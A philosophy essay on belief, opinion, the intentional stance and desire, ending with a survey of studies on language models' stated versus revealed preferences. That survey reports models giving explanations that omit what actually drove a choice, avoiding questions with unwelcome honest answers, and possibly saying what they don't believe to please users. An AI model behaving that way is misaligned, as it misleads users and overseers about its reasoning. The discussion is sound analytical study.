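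Dennett took up the idea in the 1970s and called the two states belief and opinion. Venturelli (2005) explains in *Clark sobre creencias y opiniones* that beliefs in this sense are rough dispositions that people share with animals, whereas opinions depend on language and have a definite content that is true or false. Malcolm's dog, who thinks that the cat is up the oak without having the thought, would have only beliefs. A creature's conduct automatically fits its beliefs because observers work out what it believes from what it does. Opinions guide conduct only indirectly and can fail to do so. Don would therefore believe that Katherine is his wife but hold the opinion that she is an impostor.

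Andy Clark objects that Dennett relies too heavily on language and leaves a gap between creatures with beliefs and creatures with opinions. Clark would rather explain the difference by a gradual improvement in how brains reorganise their own information, which would also let him say that a chimpanzee has real beliefs and a frog doesn't. Dennett answers that words act as labels. Once a creature can label a complicated experience, it has a simple, fixed object that it can recognise again and combine with others. Venturelli adds that Dennett wanted to keep the theory of mental content apart from the theory of consciousness, to which opinions belong. That is a reason to distinguish beliefs from opinions, but it doesn't explain how a creature without labels comes to use them.

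L. Jonathan Cohen drew a different distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe that P is to be disposed to feel it true that P when one considers the matter, and such feelings are not under our control. To accept that P is to adopt a policy of using P as a premise when deciding what to think or do, whether or not one feels it to be true. A defence lawyer, for instance, can accept in court that her client is innocent while feeling sure that he is guilty. Applied to Don, Cohen's distinction nearly reverses Dennett's. Don presumably feels it true that Katherine is an impostor, so he believes it. If he has decided to treat her as his wife anyway, for the sake of peace or because he needs her care, he accepts that she is his wife.

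*Mind and Supermind* (Frankish 2004) divides the mind into two levels to explain how an opinion could sometimes control what a person does. The basic mind is not conscious, and its beliefs come in degrees. The "supermind" consists of conscious, all-or-nothing commitments to use certain sentences as premises. A person acts on these commitments only because, in her basic mind, she wants to keep them and believes that they require the action. If that desire is weak or she isn't paying attention, she does what her basic beliefs suggest. Frankish counts a commitment as a belief only if she would rely on it when she wanted only true premises. In 2012 he suggested that delusions may not meet this condition, in which case Don has committed himself to the sentence "She is an impostor" without believing it at either level.

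Van Leeuwen distinguished factual belief from religious credence before he drew his more general contrast between mundane and groupish beliefs. A factual belief is active in every setting, guides a person's other thoughts and changes in response to evidence. A religious credence is active mainly in certain settings, such as worship, and evidence has little effect on it. Believers can elaborate it freely, and they often defer to special authorities about it. Don's delusion resembles a credence because it persists despite the evidence and doesn't affect most of his life. But no community shares it, no authority supports it and he has no ritual in which to express it. So a classification with only these two kinds of belief doesn't cover Don's delusion.

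### Whether one kind of belief would do

The philosopher Paul Grice advised against giving a word more senses than necessary. If context can explain why "believe" seems to mean different things in different sentences, we shouldn't say it has two meanings. When Don's doctor says Don believes his wife is an impostor, and his neighbour says that deep down Don believes she is his wife, they may be using one concept and drawing attention to different facts.

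Eric Marcus (not Ruth Barcan Marcus) replies in *‘Belief’ and Belief* that many words have several related senses. An animal, a diet and an appetite can all be healthy, but a diet is healthy because it helps to keep an animal healthy. He thinks that "belief" also has related senses. In his example, Jana has shot at someone and says that she believed the gun was empty. The prosecutor asks why, if she merely believed it, she didn't check. Jana answers that she had no doubt, because she thought she had just examined it. She means that she took herself to know, but the prosecutor has understood her to mean that she wasn't sure.

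One could answer that Jana and the prosecutor use "believe" for the same attitude to different propositions. A person who is sure believes that the gun is empty, and a person who isn't believes that it is probably empty, or that there is enough reason to act as if it were. Marcus objects that acting on what one takes to be a fact relates one to the world differently than acting on a likelihood. He goes downstairs to check his front door again because he only thinks it likely that he locked it. But the belief that he has *probably* locked it explains the trip just as well, so his example doesn't show that there are two attitudes. His two senses of "believe" also wouldn't help with Don, who isn't unsure of anything.

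A 2021 study by Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann provides better evidence about words. People in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu tended to use their word for "think" for matters of fact and their word for "believe" for religious matters. If "believe" were just another word for taking something to be true, we wouldn't expect the same preference in five such different places.

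Still, Grice's rule is about the meanings of words, while most pluralists make a claim about states of mind. "Jade" has a single everyday meaning, but chemists found that it covers two minerals. Pluralists can likewise grant that "belief" has one meaning and still hold that it picks out two kinds of state.

They do have to answer the objection that one state can have many effects. On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, for example, some of these effects can fail while the rest continue. Perhaps Don simply believes that Katherine is an impostor, and other states stop him from acting on it. He may find her kind, as DS found his father, and he may expect the police to laugh at him. That would explain why he stays, but not why he shows no interest in where his real wife has gone.

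The pluralists' best reply is that no single state can have all the properties that people attribute to belief. Credence comes in degrees, unlike assent, and adopting a premise is voluntary, unlike feeling sure of something. These contrasts are real, but a critic can still reserve the word "belief" for one side of each. Schwitzgebel, who calls assent a judgement, could then agree with de Sousa about the mind and disagree mainly about which part of it to call belief.

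### What a pluralist would have to predict

A pluralist might explain Don's words by his opinion and his conduct by his belief. But if his words are the only evidence for the opinion, and his conduct is the only evidence for the belief, she could explain any mismatch between the two in the same way. In Dennett's version this is nearly true by definition, because conduct determines what the beliefs are.

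To predict anything, she needs to know which state Don is in before she sees how he behaves. She also has to say when each state controls his behavior and how one can change the other. Frankish's account comes closest to doing this, because acting on a conscious commitment should take attention. If Don sometimes refuses to sit next to Katherine, he should do so less often when he is tired or busy. On the rival view, he has one belief and other states keep him from acting on it. If only the fear of ridicule stops him from looking for his real wife, he should accept an offer to search for her in secret.

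DS called his parents impostors when he could see them, but not when he spoke to them on the telephone. We couldn't have predicted this from the distinction between belief and opinion, or between belief and acceptance, because he could talk and reason equally well in both situations. Hirstein and Ramachandran's explanation fits it better. They thought the accident had damaged the connection between recognising a face and responding to it emotionally, and a familiar voice on the telephone doesn't depend on that connection.

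## A chess program that seems to want its queen out early

In the 1970s, a designer of chess programs told Daniel Dennett what was wrong with a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This is usually a mistake in chess, because weaker pieces can attack the queen and force it to retreat. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) describes the remark as useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Although the program represented many things explicitly, none of those representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

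Don's words conflicted with his conduct, but the program has no words, and its conduct consists of chess moves. A programmer can also inspect its internal workings, which were a mystery in Rudolfo's case. If the designer's remark is true, something other than a stored sentence must make it true. If it is false, we need to explain why it predicts the program's play so well.

### Three ways to predict a move

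Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. Someone taking the physical stance uses the voltages in the computer's circuits and the laws of physics to work out the circuits' next state. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the machine works as designed and reads the program to see what the machine will do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational player. They attribute to it information about the board and the goal of winning, work out the best move given that information and goal, and predict that the machine will make it.

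The same person can use all three stances, for example as the computer's repairman, redesigner and opponent. Against a good program, an opponent has no real alternative to the intentional stance, because nobody can trace the circuits or code quickly enough during a game.

The intentional stance depends on assuming that the system is rational. If a mouse sees a cat to its left and cheese to its right, we predict that it will go right. We could not predict this from the mouse's beliefs and desires if we thought it might do something stupid in light of them. When a system turns out to have flaws, we lower our estimate of how rational it is. The designer's remark is an adjustment of this kind, since it leads an opponent to expect sensible play with one bad idea added. If a program had hundreds of bad ideas, listing them would be harder than reading the code.

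In *Brainstorms*, Dennett claimed that people can predict the computer's moves by attributing beliefs to it, not that it really has beliefs. They would make the same predictions if they called these states "belief-analogues" instead. David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" has a similar use. But in *True Believers*, Dennett also asked whether having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter about which observers can only make educated guesses, or like having style or talent, where there may be nothing further inside to find.

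### How a program could acquire the habit

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that a program's text doesn't show everything that the system represents when it runs. One rule might tell it to set itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece whenever certain circumstances arise. If they usually arise early, the running system will form the goal of deploying its queen, though no line of code mentions this. A representationalist could then accept the designer's remark without difficulty. Cummins finds this version boring and assumes that the system never represents the goal at all. He describes several other ways in which the habit could arise:

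- The program considers its weaker pieces first and moves on to stronger ones only if it finds no good move. But its method of scoring moves rewards aggression, which suits the later stages of a game. Few early moves score well, so it keeps getting as far as the queen.
- The program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them in similar ways, and the program has to bring out its queen to protect its knights.
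- The program contains the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Here a line of code does state the rule, but the running system just executes it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

Cummins agrees that it is common and useful to describe systems as having information they don't represent. But he denies that a system believes a rule just because it executes the rule. A belief, he says, has to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes close to meeting this standard, but its tendency to move the queen out early doesn't.

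### When a pattern is real

Dennett's fullest answer to what makes such attributions true is an argument about patterns. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black squares. A computer then adds some random errors.

Suppose we want to send one of these pictures to someone exactly as it is. We can list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, since a choice between black and white takes one bit. Or we can state the rule for the squares and list the dots that break it. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, because ten choices between two options distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. If we allow 50 bits for stating the rule, the totals are:

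| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the rule | Compared with 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1 per cent) | 90 | 140 | saves 760 |
| 90 (10 per cent) | 900 | 950 | costs 50 more |
| 225 (25 per cent) | 2,250 | 2,300 | costs 1,400 more |

Dennett says a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The picture with 9 exceptions clearly has a pattern. Dennett is right to count the picture with 225 as patterned too, and the squares are still visible in it. It seems to fail his definition only if we list the exceptions one at a time, which is wasteful. A shorter method is to number every possible way of choosing 225 dots out of 900 and send only the number of the right one, which takes about 725 bits. Adding the rule still keeps the total below the 900 bits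 of the dot-by-dot list. When half the dots are wrong, no such method helps, and the squares are no longer visible.

Often we don't need an exact copy. Someone who knows only that the picture has squares with 25 per cent noise can bet on the colour of each dot and win three times out of four. Similarly, we can't tell from the chess designer's remark on which move the queen will come out, and the remark will sometimes be wrong, but someone who bets on it will do better than chance.

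Dennett moves from dots to chess using the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and any other cell turns or stays off. Some shapes, such as the five-cell "glider", travel across the grid. Such shapes could in principle be combined into a computer that runs a chess program, though it might take ten trillion cells. Predicting the program's next move cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who recognised the configuration as a chess player could work out a likely move in her head.

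The whole grid is visible, and one simple rule determines everything that happens on it. An observer who knew only that rule could predict every cell, but she would miss that the configuration plays chess. Knowing that would let her predict what it does with far less calculation.

### Belief without inner sentences

Fodor thought that the pattern people find in one another's behaviour must come from a cleaner pattern written in an inner language. On his view, behaviour resembles Dennett's pictures, in which errors obscure perfect squares generated by a computer.

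Dennett also made similar pictures by nearly the reverse process. He began with five blurry bands where black dots were more common than elsewhere. A program then repeatedly chose three dots in a column at random and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges emerged, although no instruction specified where to draw them. In the same way, he argues, many small processes in a brain could together produce behaviour that fits a belief, without any of them containing a statement of it. Birds' wings likewise conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though those principles aren't written in them.

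On this account, a belief attribution is true if it captures a real pattern in what a system does and would do. Inner sentences may exist, and Dennett allows that thinking may even require representations of some kind, but a belief doesn't have to be one of them.

This answers Fodor's claim that only inner sentences could explain the pattern, but it doesn't show that the designer's remark is wholly true. When we call something a belief, we expect more than one habit. A human beginner who thinks she should get her queen out early will clear a path for it, recommend the idea to a friend, and perhaps give it up after losing a few queens. If the program does none of this, the remark helps us predict its queen moves and little else. So Cummins's standard for belief matters even to someone who cares only about prediction, because a state that serves as a premise and responds to evidence affects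 behaviour in many more ways. The program comes closer to believing that its queen is under attack than to believing that it should get its queen out early.

### What the deflationists deny

Dennett's position is a form of deflationism. Deflationists can agree about how the program works and still disagree about whether it, or anyone, has beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Dennett's view soft instrumentalism, on which beliefs are real but less robustly so than people suppose. Similarly, it is true that the Congo is on the equator, though no red stripe runs through it. A soft instrumentalist denies only that a belief must be a thing in the head. Dennett declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test that would make the view more clearly realist. On this test, a system has a pattern to the extent that a short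 computer program could correctly interpret the system as having it.

Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist in any sense but recommend talking about them because it is useful. W. V. Quine, who called such talk a "dramatic idiom", came close to this view. For a hard instrumentalist, the designer's remark is strictly false, and so is the claim that the designer believes it.

Fictionalists, such as Adam Toon in his 2023 book *Mind as Metaphor*, compare attributing beliefs to telling stories. We can correct someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Oxford, even though we don't believe Holmes exists. Similarly, a fictionalist can correct someone who says the program thinks its queen should stay at home, even if the fictionalist doubts or denies that the program thinks anything. Instrumentalists compare belief talk to a scientific model, but the two views are compatible.

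Krzysztof Posłajko defends a milder anti-realism in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024). As Schwitzgebel summarises it, beliefs exist and attributions of them can be true, but ordinary people wrongly take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause behaviour. If no such states form a natural kind, the concept needs revising. Schwitzgebel doubts that the ordinary concept depends so heavily on inner causes. He thinks it contains conflicting ideas, some of which fit his own superficialism.

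Eliminativists, such as Paul Churchland, go further than any of these and regard our everyday psychology as a failed theory, like the theory that burning things give off phlogiston. They expect neuroscience to replace it. A hard instrumentalist agrees that there are no beliefs but wants to keep talking about them. An eliminativist might tolerate such talk in daily life, just as we still say the sun goes down, but sees no place for it in a mature science.

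Churchland doesn't deny that everyday psychology predicts behaviour well, but he expects neuroscience to find a better pattern, one that explains some of what now looks like noise. Dennett replies that a more accurate description may also be far harder to use. In the extreme case, a complete account of someone's neurons would be like the dot-by-dot list, which records every error without any compression. Churchland could still be right, but he needs evidence that neuroscientists will find a description that is both more accurate and simple enough to use.

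### Whether thermostats would have beliefs

A thermostat closes a switch when a room falls below 65 degrees. One could say that it wants the room to be 65 degrees and thinks closing the switch will warm it. If a thing has beliefs whenever attributing them to it successfully predicts its behavior, the thermostat seems to have beliefs.

The usual reply is that the intentional stance has to offer an advantage over the other stances, and anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict it just as easily from the design stance. Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and no single physiological explanation covers just these cases. We therefore unify facts that would otherwise seem unrelated when we say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some.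 One mechanism explains every movement of a thermostat's switch, so attributing a desire to the thermostat doesn't unify anything.

Bennett's condition has the odd result that the designer's attribution is more justified when the chess program's code contains no instruction to deploy the queen early. If the code does contain that instruction, the instruction explains all the early queen moves, and the attribution adds nothing. If the habit arises from the scoring method and the order of search, the attribution unifies moves that no single instruction explains.

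Dennett argues that the patterns we rely on when we attribute beliefs exist even if a predictor gains no advantage from using them. He imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone and so doesn't need to attribute beliefs. She would still miss these patterns. If an Earthling correctly predicted a person's arrival from a few facts about what people believed and wanted, his success would seem miraculous to her.

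### Two attributions that fit equally well

Suppose one observer says that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, and another says that it wants to attack early and can seldom find a way to do so without the queen. Both descriptions may fit every game the program has played. But if it searches its weaker pieces' moves first, we can test them with an opening in which a knight has a strong attacking move. The first observer will predict a queen move, but the program will play the knight move, as the second observer predicts.

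Dennett argues that when two accounts of a person's beliefs disagree, there may be no fact about which one gives her real beliefs. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, and each predicts her behaviour well over many years, but they treat different actions as noise. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett says, his account as a whole need not be better, because he has been wrong elsewhere, perhaps about whether she would order steak or lobster.

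Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation of a person could be correct, but compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. He doesn't accept every interpretation, though, and thinks an interpreter who has to claim that Ella took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil is probably wrong.

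It is easier to accept that there may be no fact about exactly what the chess program is trying to do with its queen than to accept the same about Ella's decision. Dennett grants that in her last seconds the evidence would favour Brown, but says it would come from details invisible from the intentional stance. Some of that evidence might be visible from the stance, however. If Ella consciously resolved to act, or told someone so, that is the kind of fact people ordinarily cite when they say what someone intends. A deflationist who counts such facts can still accept some indeterminacy, but less than in Dennett's example.

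### Whether a pattern can cause a move

We say that the program lost because it thought it should get its queen out early. Fodor held that a mental state can cause behaviour only if the system explicitly represents the state's content. If he is right and the program has no such representation, attributing this belief to it may help us predict the loss but doesn't explain it.

Dennett answers that anyone who discovers a predictive pattern of this kind has discovered a causal power, because the pattern makes a difference that experimenters can test. He imagines a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where it will lead fewer people to believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the letters matters less than changing what the sign says. To predict the size of the crowd, we need to know what people will believe when they read the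 sign.

The example shows that what people believe makes a difference, but Fodor could agree and say it does so through representations in their heads. Schwitzgebel replies more modestly that "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, and the slope of a curve can increase because its equation is exponential.

The comparison with fragility suits the chess program. Saying that it moved its queen because it thinks it should bring its queen out early comes close to explaining a move by a habit of making such moves. We still learn from this that the move wasn't a response to some unusual threat, and that the program would probably have done the same against another opponent. But it doesn't explain why the program has the habit. For that we need Cummins's details about scoring and search. Dennett accepts this limit, and says that a theory which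 assumes intelligence must eventually explain how the system's design produces it.

### Choosing a description for a purpose

Suppose the program's owners make it print comments during play. On the third move it brings out its queen and prints, "I always develop my knights first." An intellectualist who treats the comment as sincere will say that the program believes in developing its knights first, while a functionalist will give more weight to the moves. A deflationist would ask what we want to know. An opponent should go by the moves, and someone predicting the next comment should go by the earlier comments. The deflationist thinks that once we have described both patterns and how they relate, there is no further fact about which one is the program's real belief.

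This resembles Schwitzgebel's advice about Juliet, but he allowed a choice of description only where the facts don't settle which to use. Deflationists think this is the case whenever two patterns conflict and both are useful. The choice still has limits, because a purpose can't create a pattern. Astrologers have an elaborate system for describing people, but Dennett observes that although people have got rich by selling its patterns, nobody has done so by betting on them.

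Dennett and Churchland also suggest why it is tempting to rely on a person's words to settle what she believes. Her state of mind may be as complex and blurred as the bands of dots were at first, but when she speaks she has to choose a particular sentence. Because the sentence is definite, it is easy to assume that the belief behind it is too. If they are right, a clear statement is weak evidence of an equally clear belief.

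Deflationism leaves open some questions about a conflict between words and conduct, such as whether the program's comments and moves have a common source and whether correcting the comments would change its play. Similarly, Don's wife may not care whether his doctors call his delusion a belief, but she needs to know whether he could start acting on what he says every day.

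## What people and language models say they want, and what they choose

A smoker sincerely tells her doctor that she wants to stop, then buys another packet on the way home. She has twice set a date for quitting, and she would be delighted to wake up without the craving. An observer could conclude that she wants to stop or that she wants to smoke, depending on whether they judge by her words or by her purchase.

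Both may be right. Juliet would contradict herself if she believed that the races are equally intelligent and that they aren't, but people often want two things that they can't have together. The smoker's case instead raises two questions: what makes either state a desire, and whether what she says on reflection should count for more than what she buys.

### What makes a state a desire

On the functional account, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Robert Stalnaker defined the two together in 1984, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). Someone desires that P if she tends to do what would bring P about if her beliefs were true. She believes that P if she tends to do what would satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. The smoker walks into a shop that she believes sells cigarettes, so she wants cigarettes. She also wants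 to stop if she is disposed to chew nicotine gum and avoid friends who smoke. If she does neither, her remark to the doctor is the only evidence that she wants to stop, and she may have made it to please him.

Timothy Schroeder thinks this account mistakes a common effect of desire for desire itself. On his theory, wanting something consists in the brain treating it as a reward. When the person perceives or thinks that it has come about, a learning signal strengthens whatever led up to it. Desire usually leads to action and pleasure, but neither is essential to it. Nicotine complicates the smoker's case because it acts chemically on the reward system, so it could strengthen her habit of buying cigarettes even if she got nothing from them that she wanted.

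Chris Heathwood distinguishes wanting something in the sense of being disposed to try to get it from wanting it in the sense of finding it genuinely appealing. Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he found turned off, for no further reason. He would want the radios on only in the first sense, and a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes may want them only in that sense too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition to do it comes from reasoning towards its basic goals, which would exclude actions done from addiction or rote habit.

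Another view gives special authority to what a person says she wants after thinking about it. Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. The addict identifies with the second desire and regards the first as not truly his own. In the same way, one could say that the smoker *really* wants to stop. This view resembles intellectualism about belief but has the advantage that "I want to stop" can be a resolution as well as a report. Saying it as a resolution helps settle which desire she identifies with, but not which one she will act on. A doctor deciding whether to offer her nicotine patches should therefore go by what she says, even though her purchases are the better guide for a shopkeeper deciding how many packets to order.

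### What a choice reveals

Economists often infer what people want from what they buy rather than from what they say. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, someone who buys one thing when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. But a choice alone does not settle what she believes or what she wants, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain it.

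Suppose a ticket pays 100 if p is true and nothing otherwise, and someone refuses to buy it for 40. If she cares only about her average winnings, the ticket is worth 100 times her credence in p, so her credence is below 0.4. But she might have a credence of 0.6 and hate losing money. She would then see a 0.6 chance of gaining 60 and a 0.4 chance of losing 40. If a loss weighs λ times as much with her as an equal gain, she will refuse when

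0.4 × 40 × λ > 0.6 × 60, which means when λ > 36/16 = 2.25.

Her refusal therefore fits either a low credence in p with an ordinary attitude to losses, or a higher credence with a strong dislike of them. To distinguish these, one could offer her a second ticket, also for 40, that pays 100 if p is false. She will buy it if her credence in p is 0.3 and she weighs gains and losses equally, but refuse it if her credence is 0.6 and she weighs losses more than 2.25 times as heavily as gains. However, she will also refuse both tickets if her credence is 0.3 and she disapproves of gambling. Each new choice rules out some combinations of belief and desire only given assumptions about her other beliefs and desires.

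The smoker's choice is just as ambiguous. Her desire to smoke may be stronger than her desire to stop, or she may want above all to stop but believe that one more packet won't make any difference.

### Choices between imagined outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, answering only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, and then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), which gives

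P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the probability is 0.5. The further apart they are, the more predictable the choice.

Utilities can't explain choices that go in circles, as when a model picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot and a parrot over a kayak. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three options would produce a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

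Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, some of them disturbing. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that it may deny this preference if asked directly.

However, the models did not receive what they chose, and the paper describes its main method as eliciting stated preferences. The experiment shows that a model's answers are highly consistent with one another, but a desire should also affect what the model does. A system that had only learned how people tend to rank things like kayaks and parrots could answer just as consistently.

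### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tried to compare what models say with what they choose. They wrote 23 general questions and paraphrased each ten times to estimate how often a model endorses a principle. They then counted how often its choices in specific scenarios followed that principle. A model that endorsed a principle 90 per cent of the time and followed it 50 per cent would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on about 84 per cent of the general questions, so the researchers left it out.

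Some of these deviations aren't inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would make a car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two people, and accepting the sacrifice of one person doesn't commit anyone to sacrificing two. Another general question was whether *people* care more about looks than money in a partner. In the scenarios, the model answered as Peter or Kate. It chose the better-looking partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate. When asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility but not her sex, the detail that had changed its answer. This is good evidence against trusting its explanations, but weak evidence about what the model wants.

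Forcing a model to choose can also create the appearance of a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in abstract comparisons and then through choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, presumably because only its firmer answers remained. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many declined nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

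That last result suggests that many of the forced choices expressed no settled preference. It doesn't show that the models act against their stated values, since it rests on the few choices they still made. Reminding a model of its stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas didn't reliably make it follow that ranking more closely, and Claude models followed theirs less closely after the reminder.

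### Making models do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the choices in both *Utility Engineering* and *Alignment Revisited* had no consequences for the models. They gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten companies, and each model had to start on the task it picked.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text, and the difference was larger for more capable models.

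In another study, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The researchers wrote twenty others by looking at what models produce when told to write whatever they like, then writing questions that would prompt it. Nearly every model favoured these "leisure" questions over all other kinds. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Such a question scored 310 points lower on the chess rating scale than an otherwise similar one, so models would choose it over the similar one about one time in seven.

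In a third, models chose between pieces of professional work. They favoured scientific and technical jobs, and tasks from real estate came last.

These results are better evidence of desire than answers about kayaks, because the model then does what it chose. But they have the same ambiguity as the refused ticket. A model might avoid real estate because it dislikes the work, or because it wants to do well and expects to do that work badly. The leisure result may simply be a habit, like the chess program's early queen moves, since those questions call for the kind of text that a model is already most likely to write.

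It is also unclear what counts as a meaningful consequence for a model. Economists give people's choices consequences by attaching money to them, which works because people want money. Having to alphabetise 160 words is a meaningful consequence for a model only if it already wants to avoid the task. A dispositionalist can reply that wanting to avoid the task is just having a stable tendency to avoid it, in many settings and by various means, but the experiment shows the tendency in only one setting.

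*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better at a writing task when success would bring about an outcome they prefer. A person who cared about the outcome would presumably try harder. The study found no good evidence that the models' preferences motivated them this way. Wang and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Zhou and Ackerman that also found no reliable effect. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive the money.

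The two findings are compatible. If a model already writes as well as it can, nothing could make it write better, but it can always stop earlier or later. Persistence therefore seems more promising to measure. People also judge how much the smoker wants to quit more by how long she keeps trying than by how well she chews the gum.

### Whether the choices survive a change of task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on wording by translating the questions into other languages, adding typos, relabelling the options and inserting pages of code. The utilities of the two GPT-4o models they tested hardly changed.

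Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that these are the wrong changes to test, because in real use a model is usually in the middle of some task. They asked five models to make the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task, and collected over 1.2 million answers. In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the better "vibes" or the higher life expectancy. Their choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons between two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed its answers most often.

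In the other experiment, the broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life into about four for one, or about twenty-five for one.

This is weaker evidence against the claim that models have utilities than it sounds. On the curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a shift in utility equal to the difference between saving 100 lives and saving 247 is enough to produce the median change. Exchange rates magnify small instabilities, which makes them too unreliable to quote as facts about a model, but the order of the model's preferences may be more reliable.

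It is also unclear whether all of these changes are changes of preference. A speechwriter can praise a country in a speech without liking it any better, and the video task required the model to speak as the person presenting the script. Trhlik and colleagues reply that they never told a model to be someone else. However, a model writing for Reddit may still choose whatever suits a Reddit post. If so, there is no special reason to treat the answers it gives with no task as its own view either. Trhlik and colleagues found that this neutral setting is a distinct context with its own bias, since all five models leaned further towards richer countries there than they did on average.

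*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained a model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, then recovered that degree from its choices on menus it had not seen in training. So the statistical method can find a utility function when one exists. Without this training, model families varied nearly fourfold in their attitude to risk. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results also vary with the prompt, the version and the subject, and advises against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

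### Whether a model's outputs promote goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They don't think it matters much that a chatbot acts mainly by producing text, since a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein's strongest positive evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software. Such an agent can break a large job into parts, write the code, run tests and try another approach when the first one fails. On the functional account, we would expect this behavior from something that wants the program to work. They have reservations, however, because the user sets the goal, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and training may have produced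 a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority.

The first reservation seems weak, because an employee's goals often come from her manager and still explain what she does. But we can also say why she adopts those goals, for example because she wants her salary. It's harder to say what a coding agent wants apart from the current job.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They offer two replies. One is that each session involves a different agent with its own desires, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. The other is that all the varied outputs serve a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe to achieve it.

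The second reply can be tested, and Wang and colleagues' results give it mixed support. A model that wants to please should avoid questions with unwelcome answers, as their models did. But a wish to please doesn't explain why a model would pick a question that resembled its own free writing, since that choice didn't please anyone more. If every output counts as an attempt to please someone, the hypothesis predicts nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the matter open and call for more research on how far models' strategies stay the same when the prompt changes.

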